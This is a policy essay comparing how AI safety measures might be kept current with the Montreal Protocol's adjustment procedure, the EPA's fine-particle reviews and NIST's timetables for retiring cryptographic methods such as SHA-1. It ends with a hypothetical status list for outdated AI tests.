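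A single national rulebook would spare companies from conflicting state requirements, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A national regulator could also have more expertise than a small state office. But a three-year bar on state laws is long for this technology. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. If Congress also wrote the definitions into statute and let no agency update them, states could not correct an outdated threshold while they waited for Congress to act.

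If federal law set only minimum requirements, New York could still add reporting duties and California could still lower its threshold. Companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, but lawmakers could see how a change worked in one state before adopting it nationally. Even without preemption, a federal definition would influence California's threshold, because the state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with that definition where the purposes of SB 53 allow.

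## Scientific panels in ozone and air quality law

A revision of the EU code applies only to companies that sign it, and the AI Office does not have to reply if the Scientific Panel finds a measure out of date. Two older regimes handle these problems differently. Countries that join the ozone treaty accept in advance that later meetings may tighten its limits on the chemicals it lists. In the United States, the Clean Air Act sets a deadline for reviewing air quality limits and requires the government to explain any important departure from its scientific advisers' recommendations.

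### The ozone panels

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The original text required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs from 1986 levels. These gases were then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

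The drafters expected to revise these limits. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* reproduces Article 6, which requires member countries to assess the treaty's controls "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter". Before each assessment, they convene expert panels. One covers atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals. The third matters as much as the first because a government is unlikely to agree to give up a refrigerant without knowing what could replace it. The panels report findings and options to governments, which set the limits.

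### How an adjustment works

Governments can tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers through a procedure called an "adjustment":

1. The treaty's secretariat sends a proposal, based on the assessments, to all member countries at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The countries try to reach consensus. If they fail, the *Montreal Protocol* allows a two-thirds vote "as a last resort", which must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.
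3. The decision binds every member, even those that voted against it. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice.

No parliament has to ratify the new limit, because each country accepted this procedure when it joined. A United Nations handbook records that the members used it at their second and fourth meetings. In London in 1990, they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 for developed countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996.

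A smaller change, to the limit on HCFCs, shows how a panel's finding can lead to a new number. Many manufacturers had adopted HCFCs in place of CFCs because they do less harm to the ozone layer, so governments capped them at first instead of banning them. From 1996, the cap on a developed country's yearly HCFC consumption was:

cap = 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption + its 1989 HCFC consumption

The treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone the gas can destroy. A country that had consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989 could therefore consume 510 tonnes of HCFCs a year (310 + 200).

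In its 1994 assessment, the science panel calculated that ending HCFC emissions by 2004 would reduce the excess of ozone-destroying chlorine over the next 50 years by about 5%. Governments met in Vienna in December 1995 and cut the percentage in the formula from 3.1 to 2.8. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they did so "on the basis of the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". The new figure became binding eight months later, on 5 August 1996. The country in the example lost 30 tonnes of its allowance, or about 6%.

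The panel had modelled a complete end to emissions, so its finding supported a tighter limit but not 2.8% specifically. Governments negotiated that figure.

### Why new chemicals take longer

Adjustments can change the amount and timing of cuts only for chemicals in the treaty's annexes. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A government that joined in 1988 knew it might face deeper cuts in CFCs, but it had not agreed to limit chemicals that its industry did not yet sell.

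Governments adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect in mid-1998. The amendment, which needed 20 ratifications, could have taken effect on 1 January 1999 but did not do so until November 1999.

The most important recent amendment dates from 2016 and covers HFCs, which replaced many of the older gases. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so regulating them widened the treaty's purpose. The amendment's text, published in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024), puts HFCs in a new annex, with limits from 2019, and extends the adjustment procedure to the figures for how much each gas warms the climate. Governments had to ratify the first limits on HFCs, but they can tighten them by adjustment.

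### The five-year review of US air quality limits

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for six common air pollutants. The limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA may not consider cost when setting a limit, but states may do so when planning how to meet it.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to EPA's air quality limits, describes how the agency must review them. EPA had to complete "a thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them by the end of 1980, and must complete another every five years after that. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, an independent body of seven experts, is due to give its recommendations about a year before each deadline. EPA's Administrator makes the final decision but must explain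 any important difference from the committee's advice.

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how EPA divides the work. Its research staff summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and the committee checks whether the summary is sound and up to date. Policy officials then advise the Administrator on whether to change the limit. This keeps the scientific assessment partly separate from the office that runs the air pollution programme.

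### Fine-particle limits from 1997 to 2024

EPA has changed which particles it regulates as well as how strictly it regulates them. Its rules first covered visible smoke and later only particles under 10 micrometres across. In 1997, EPA added limits on particles under 2.5 micrometres, or PM2.5, because studies had linked smaller particles more closely to illness and death. McCray and colleagues doubt that regulators would have redefined the problem so readily without mandatory reviews.

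| Decision | Yearly average limit for PM2.5, in micrograms per cubic metre | Years since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | |
| 2006 | 15 (kept) | 9 |
| 2012 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 12 (kept) | 8 |
| 2024 | 9 | 3 |

EPA took more than five years to reach each of its three decisions from 2006 to 2020. In EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2006), the Administrator kept the yearly limit at 15, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009, the D.C. Circuit returned that decision to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained it. After further lawsuits over delay, EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, under a court-approved deadline.

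At the next review, the committee worked without its panel of particle specialists, which the first Trump administration had disbanded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, hosted the dismissed specialists, who sent EPA their own recommendations. Some committee members wanted to keep the limit at 12 because they thought the link between fine particles and deaths was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the average was already below 12.

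In EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020), the Administrator sided with the first group, partly because the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5 µg/m³, above the limit of 12. But that average depends on where researchers happened to work, so it is weak evidence that air at 12 is safe.

In 2021, the Biden administration dismissed the committee and named seven members, two of whom had served on the old one, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. EPA also reopened the decision without waiting for the next five-year review. Instead of writing a new scientific assessment, it published a supplement in 2022 on important studies published since the last assessment.

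This time the committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. EPA's final rule, *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), set the limit at 9. Both the evidence and most of the committee's members had changed since 2020, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the new advice.

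### The dispute since 2025

The second Trump administration has opposed the new limit, but it remained in force in November 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | EPA lowers the limit from 12 to 9 |
| 28 January 2025 | EPA dismisses the advisory committee |
| November 2025 | EPA asks the D.C. Circuit to strike down the limit |
| February 2026 | EPA misses the deadline for deciding which areas fail the limit |
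| 9 March 2026 | EPA names a new committee |
| 26 June 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the limit |
| 17 July 2026 | A federal court in California orders EPA to decide on the areas by 7 February 2027 |
| 28 August 2026 | Business groups and 25 states ask the Supreme Court to review the June ruling |
| 2 October 2026 | EPA publishes its intended decisions on the areas |

EPA first told the court that it would try to replace the limit through the usual public procedure, but then asked the judges to remove the limit instead. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees this as part of a wider effort by the administration to avoid that procedure.

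EPA mainly argued that the Act requires a thorough review before every revision, and that the 2022 supplement did not qualify as such a review. The court ruled that this requirement applies only to the five-year reviews. Repeating the full review for every change would stop EPA "from responding promptly to changes in the relevant science", in words Vargas quotes.

The ruling also makes it easier to loosen a limit quickly. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026) said the current EPA had wanted to reconsider the particle limit and now knew it could do so without a thorough review. The agency would still need evidence that the new limit protected health.

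The limit has little effect until EPA decides which areas fail it, because states only then have to plan how to clean up the air there. Senator Blunt Rochester's office complained in *PM2.5 Letter to EPA on Area Designations* (2026) that EPA had apparently not sent the preliminary letters due by 9 October 2025. Guillén's *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations* (2026) reports that after campaign groups and states sued, EPA asked for another year and a half, but the judge gave it less than seven months. EPA then announced its plans in *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*.

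The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) that the Biden administration bypassed the review that Congress required. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, found no sign by 17 November that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case.

The advisory committee had no members for more than a year. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the committee's former members learned of their dismissal from an email about a "reset". The new members first met in public on 22 July 2026.

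The new members listed in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) include employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons. Two others work for state environmental agencies, and EPA said their selection would give state regulators a stronger voice. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the new members is an academic researcher, although academics usually hold most of the seats. The law reserves one seat for a physician. Joselow (2026) reported in the New York Times that EPA gave it to an ophthalmologist, whereas earlier holders had studied how air pollution causes disease.

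Both parties have now replaced the committee's members. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), by a lawyer who follows the committee, suggests that courts may come to doubt the committee's objectivity and give its advice less weight. However, the advice members gave before they were dismissed still counted in court. The D.C. Circuit judged the 2024 decision on the evidence EPA had at the time, including the committee's unanimous view that 12 was too high.

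### How often US programmes build in review

Officials promise regular review more often than they carry it out. McCray and colleagues looked for US programmes that practised "planned adaptation", meaning that they committed in advance to re-evaluating their rules and collected new evidence for that purpose.

McCray and colleagues assembled 32 initiatives. Eleven came from an earlier survey by two government lawyers, and twelve from asking officials, administrative lawyers and others. The other nine were government-wide reforms, such as presidential orders to review old rules. To pass the first check, an initiative had to have been carried out and to involve substantive changes to rules. More than half failed. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years that the researchers could not confirm anyone had kept.

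Some other programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, and others did not use the evidence they gathered. For example, the US highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to change a rule.

Only five programmes qualified:

- air quality limits
- air safety
- the monitoring of medicines after their approval
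- human nutrition standards
- animal nutrition standards

The share of US programmes that adapt in this way is probably much lower than five in 32 (about 16%), because McCray and colleagues searched for promising examples. Their survey is also more than 15 years old.

The five programmes changed rules or practice, though unevenly. EPA had adjusted its particle limits three times since 1980. The independent board that investigates transport accidents had issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had adopted more than 80% of them. Nutrition reviews became irregular after they lost their core funding. McCray and colleagues conclude that planned adaptation is feasible and "at least minimally effective".

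McCray and colleagues also found that pressure for these reviews generally came from outside the agencies. Congress, for example, imposed the five-year air reviews on EPA. Officials had understandable reasons to be reluctant, such as small budgets and the difficulty of enforcing a rule that might soon change. The Commission itself promised the EU code's two-year review, and several of the promises that McCray and colleagues could not confirm were also self-imposed. The Commission's contracts for new AI tests are a better sign, because they will provide evidence for a review. EPA's particle programme did this on a larger scale, timing ten years of research to inform future decisions.

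Interest in the idea has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that covered driverless cars and synthetic biology. Oye and Petersen were on the conference's scientific committee.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pollutants are much easier to measure than AI risks. Nine micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1997, so regulators can compare readings over decades. By contrast, AI tests become useless once nearly every model passes, so new ones have to be developed. Air quality measurements can still be disputed near a limit. Jones reports concerns that a common type of monitor reads too high, which could determine whether some counties meet the limit.

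Pollutants also stay the same between reviews, whereas AI models change. A CFC molecule did as much damage in 1995 as in 1985, though scientists understood it better. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the four years between ozone assessments and about 33,000-fold in the five years between air quality reviews. An AI regulator that copied these intervals would be far too slow.

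The third difference is access to data. The particle specialists whom the Trump administration dismissed could keep advising because they could still read the published studies. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel would find this much harder if the Commission removed them, because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models and the members would lose their way to obtain confidential documents.

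The ozone treaty's method of advance consent does not depend on any of these conditions. In the EU code, it could cover routine updates as well as emergencies. The code's tests and numbers, including its description of an outside attacker, could go in an annex that the AI Office may update after the Scientific Panel publishes an opinion and a short notice period passes. Adding a new category of risk would still require new signatures, just as adding a new chemical to the treaty requires ratification.

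The treaty's voting rule would transfer less well to the code. Governments, not chemical manufacturers, vote on ozone limits. If the code's signatories voted on updates, companies would decide how strictly to regulate themselves. They could also escape an update more easily than a country can, because a signatory may leave the code at any time, while a country may leave the ozone treaty only after four years and with a year's notice. Even so, a company would have to leave publicly to avoid a new test, whereas now it can choose not to sign.

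The AI Office could promise to answer the panel's opinions, but a promise would be weaker than EPA's legal duty to explain why it departs from expert advice. A court enforced that duty after EPA's 2006 decision on particle pollution. Fixed deadlines also work better when someone can sue to enforce them, but an AI test can become outdated before a lawsuit ends.

EPA's 2022 supplement is a model for faster reviews. The AI Office could re-examine one failing test using only the evidence published since the last review, and leave the rest of the code alone. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies well here, since reviewing unrelated measures in full would delay the fix without improving it. A regulator could also use a quick review to weaken a measure, so such reviews should still require published evidence and a panel opinion.

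The panel would need protection from the political turnover that has affected EPA's committee. Because the members' terms all end at about the same time, a Commission that disliked the panel's advice could replace most of them in 2028 without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms would make this harder and also keep experienced members in place when a review of the code ran past the end of a term.

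## How outdated cryptographic methods are withdrawn

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives each cryptographic method it approves a status, and often a date when that status will change. Companies can therefore find out years in advance when they will have to stop using a method. AI safety has no comparable list, and the EU's Scientific Panel has no express power to flag a measure as outdated.

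NIST's rules apply to federal agencies and affect companies that sell to them. Other businesses do not have to follow them.

### Status labels

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest, which works like a fingerprint. A digital signature, calculated with a secret key, shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Key length is the number of bits in a key, and within one method a longer key is harder to break.

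NIST's transition guidance, which Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, last revised in full, uses four main labels:

| Label | What users may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the method, within NIST's guidance |
| Deprecated | Use it for now, but accept some security risk |
| Legacy use | Read or check information that someone protected earlier |
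| Disallowed | Protect nothing new with it |

A method can be withdrawn for one purpose and still allowed for another. Under an August 2015 policy listed in NIST (2022), federal agencies should stop creating signatures with the hash function SHA-1 but may still check old ones. Without that exception, an agency could not confirm who had signed a contract ten years earlier.

The labels are based on a common measure of strength, counted in bits. A method has 112 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^112 operations. RSA, a widely used method for signatures and key exchange, reaches this level with a 2048-bit key. NIST has proposed raising the minimum from 112 to 128 bits at the end of 2030 (Archer, 2024, *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*). The weakest approved method would then be about 65,000 (2^16) times harder to break, and the same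 date would apply to every method below the new minimum.

### Reviews, comments and outside attacks

An internal NIST board periodically reviews the agency's older cryptographic publications and asks for public comments before NIST decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw each one. NIST first published the transition guidance in January 2011 and issued new editions in November 2015 and March 2019. It released a draft of the next edition in October 2024, which was still a draft in March 2026. When a new edition replaces an old one, NIST adds a cover sheet to the old one with the withdrawal date and the name of its successor, so that readers don't mistake it for current advice.

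Public comments can expose weaknesses in a timetable for withdrawing cryptographic methods. In November 2024, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) set out a draft plan for replacing methods that quantum computers could break. The draft would have deprecated the weaker of these methods after 2030 and disallowed all of them after 2035. NIST took comments for 59 days and then put them online. Moody announced the draft on a public mailing list (*NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2024), where a reader, Mike Gardiner, found it odd that a method could be fully acceptable a few months before NIST disallowed it. He asked why NIST did not deprecate all the methods in 2030 or 2033. The final plan deprecates them all after 2030, at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). Others may have made the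 same point, so Gardiner's question did not necessarily prompt the change.

NIST also depends on outside researchers to look for weaknesses in its algorithms, which it publishes in full so that anyone can examine them. While choosing algorithms to resist quantum computers, it held six open conferences between 2018 and 2025, with public calls for papers.

### The retirement of SHA-1

The hash function SHA-1 came into use in 1995. Its digests are 160 bits long, so two different messages can in principle have the same digest, which is called a "collision". An attacker who could create collisions might prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same digest, then persuade someone to sign the harmless one. The signature would also be valid for the harmful contract.

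With a 160-bit digest, finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 attempts. The trouble began when researchers found a shortcut. The dates up to 2017 come from Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) and Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022), two reposted press reports:

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Researchers describe a theoretical collision attack | |
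| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 | 6 years |
| 2013 | NIST disallows it for signatures, with limited exceptions | 2 years |
| February 2017 | Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google disclose the first practical technique | 3 to 4 years |
| December 2022 | NIST sets an end date for all uses | Almost 6 years |
| 31 December 2030 | SHA-1 retires completely | 8 years |

Withdrawing SHA-1 completely will take about 25 years, including almost 14 after the first practical attack. NIST ended the most dangerous use first, disallowing new SHA-1 signatures more than three years before anyone could produce a collision in practice. Many other uses do not depend on collisions being hard to find, so ending them was less urgent.

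Companies acted later than government. SecurityWeek reports that the firms that issue website security certificates stopped using SHA-1 for them on 1 January 2017, only weeks before the practical attack.

The last stage is harder to defend, because NIST's 2022 plan allowed SHA-1 to continue for another eight years even though it cited a 2020 paper by Leurent and Peyrin as evidence that attacks on the remaining uses had become more severe. NIST recommended replacing SHA-1 sooner, but the long period gives manufacturers time to redesign products and submit them for testing again. Vumetric's *NIST Retires SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022) quotes the NIST scientist Chris Celi as saying that after 2030 the federal government will not buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1. This gives manufacturers a reason to meet the deadline, because they would otherwise lose a large customer.

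### The move to post-quantum methods

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other common public-key methods. Nobody has built one, but estimates of how large it would need to be have fallen. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a 2012 estimate that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take a billion physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2019 the estimate was 20 million.

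The danger begins before such a machine exists, because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them later. A medical record that must stay secret for 30 years therefore needs protection now. NIST finished its first three replacement standards in August 2024. In October 2026, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, published the final transition plan. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives these dates for the old methods:

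| Deadline | What changes |
|---|---|
| End of 2030 | NIST deprecates the old methods; the most sensitive federal systems must already use new ones to establish shared keys |
| End of 2031 | The same systems must use new methods for signatures |
| End of 2035 | NIST disallows the old methods |

Earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026). This plan allows a little over 11 years from the first replacement standards to the final date, near the bottom of that range. Agencies have also started slowly. EconoTimes reports that Congress's auditors found in October that none of 24 federal agencies had fully addressed the three preparatory practices the auditors reviewed.

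In December, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their transition. A day later, NIST (2026) urged all organisations to do the same and asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Geller (2026) found no expert evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. NIST does not appear to have changed the 2030 and 2035 dates.

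### 1024-bit RSA and shorter warnings

A disallowed method can remain in use for years in old equipment. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), NIST's first transition guidance, gave federal agencies until the end of 2013 to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys, but some older systems still rely on such keys.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack 1024-bit RSA keys with less computation. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, explains that one makes it easier to forge signatures and the other makes it easier to factor keys, which means finding the secret prime numbers behind a public key. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computing costs and says one forgery takes four billion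 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, an attacker would need about 46 days.

By the common measure, a 1024-bit RSA key has about 80 bits of strength, and a 3.5-fold reduction in the work needed to break it removes fewer than two of them. A 2048-bit key has 112 bits, which makes it about four billion times (2^32) harder to break, and Kovacs confirms that keys of that length remain secure. Organisations that had followed NIST's deadline had nothing to fix, but the finding matters for those that had not, including private companies that NIST's rules never covered.

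Other results from 2026 suggest that AI could shorten the time between the first sign of a weakness and a usable attack. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle chips to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September, 16 days after the previous record was set.

A researcher at Anthropic, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, developed an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, the scheme had survived two years of expert review, and the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, recovering a secret key went from taking about 2^64 operations to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from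 NIST's process.

NIST's open process worked well here, because the attack came before anyone had to remove HAWK from products. A similar discovery about a method in wide use would be much more serious. SHA-1's users had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the practical one. If that gap shrank to one year, organisations that need ten years to replace a method would be exposed for nine. To prevent that, NIST would have to deprecate methods on weaker evidence, and would sometimes retire one that was still safe.

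### An AI test with a status and a date

As an illustration, suppose the AI Office kept a similar list for AI evaluations. No regulator has adopted the labels or dates below. One entry is a set of 500 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. In January 2027, the Scientific Panel publishes an opinion that models of very different ability now get almost the same score on it. The AI Office responds with this timetable:

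| From | Label | What a company may do with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2027 | Acceptable | Cite a low score as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| 1 March 2027 | Deprecated | Cite a score only alongside a harder test, and explain the remaining uncertainty |
| 1 September 2027 | Disallowed for new risk assessments | Submit no new Model Report that relies on it |
| 1 September 2027 | Legacy use | Keep old scores to compare models over time |

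The dates for deprecating and banning an AI safety measure would have to be much closer together than in cryptography. NIST waited two years between deprecating SHA-1 and banning new signatures with it, and AI models would improve far too much in that time.

The AI Office could publish the list as guidance on the code's state-of-the-art requirement. Every signatory would then learn of a failed test at the same time.

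A broken safeguard would need different treatment, because a deprecation period would only give attackers time to exploit it. If a filter failed, the AI Office could immediately disallow it as a company's main defence but let the company keep it as an extra layer.

### Replacements and measures of strength

When NIST retired SHA-1, it could tell users to switch to SHA-2 or SHA-3, which it had already approved. An AI regulator retiring an outdated test might have no better one to recommend. If it disallowed the only test of a dangerous ability, companies would have to either stop measuring that ability or keep using a test known to be useless.

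One solution is to assume by default that a model has the dangerous ability, and to require the company to protect it accordingly until a better test exists. This would be expensive for makers of weaker models, but it would give them a reason to pay for a new test. Safeguards have no equally convenient default. If nothing can replace a failed safeguard, the company may have to restrict the model.

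Replacements for outdated cryptographic methods are not always secure. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on structured lattices, a type of mathematical grid. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems with several outside cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the attack also means that larger versions of these standards would gain strength against quantum computers more slowly than experts had believed.

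The group published its assessment two weeks after receiving the results, and NIST confirmed its confidence in the standards three days later. The reviewers worked quickly because they could check a mathematical argument and compare the computation it required with that of known attacks. They advised organisations to continue the transition, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. They also wanted NIST to approve more varied alternatives, including less efficient ones. AI companies could similarly use several kinds of test for each danger, so that they would still have some evidence if one test failed.

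Strength is harder to measure in AI safety than in cryptography. Cryptographers can disagree about how soon an attack will improve, but they largely agree on how to count the operations it takes. AI safety has no common unit for how well a test detects a dangerous ability or how much a safeguard reduces a risk. Regulators could count the hours skilled testers need to defeat a filter, and a drop from 40 hours to two would clearly justify a worse label. But the result would depend on who the testers were, and it could fall to minutes once one of them published a working trick.

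An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on expert judgement, and companies would have more room to contest its labels. The regulator could limit disputes by publishing its criteria in advance. One criterion might be to deprecate a test when two models score within three percentage points of each other on it but perform very differently on harder tasks.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Outside researchers found SHA-1's weaknesses because NIST had published the algorithm. The AI Office plans to keep its tests private, so few outsiders could discover that one had stopped working. The AI Office could give vetted researchers access to the tests and publish the distribution of models' scores without revealing the questions.
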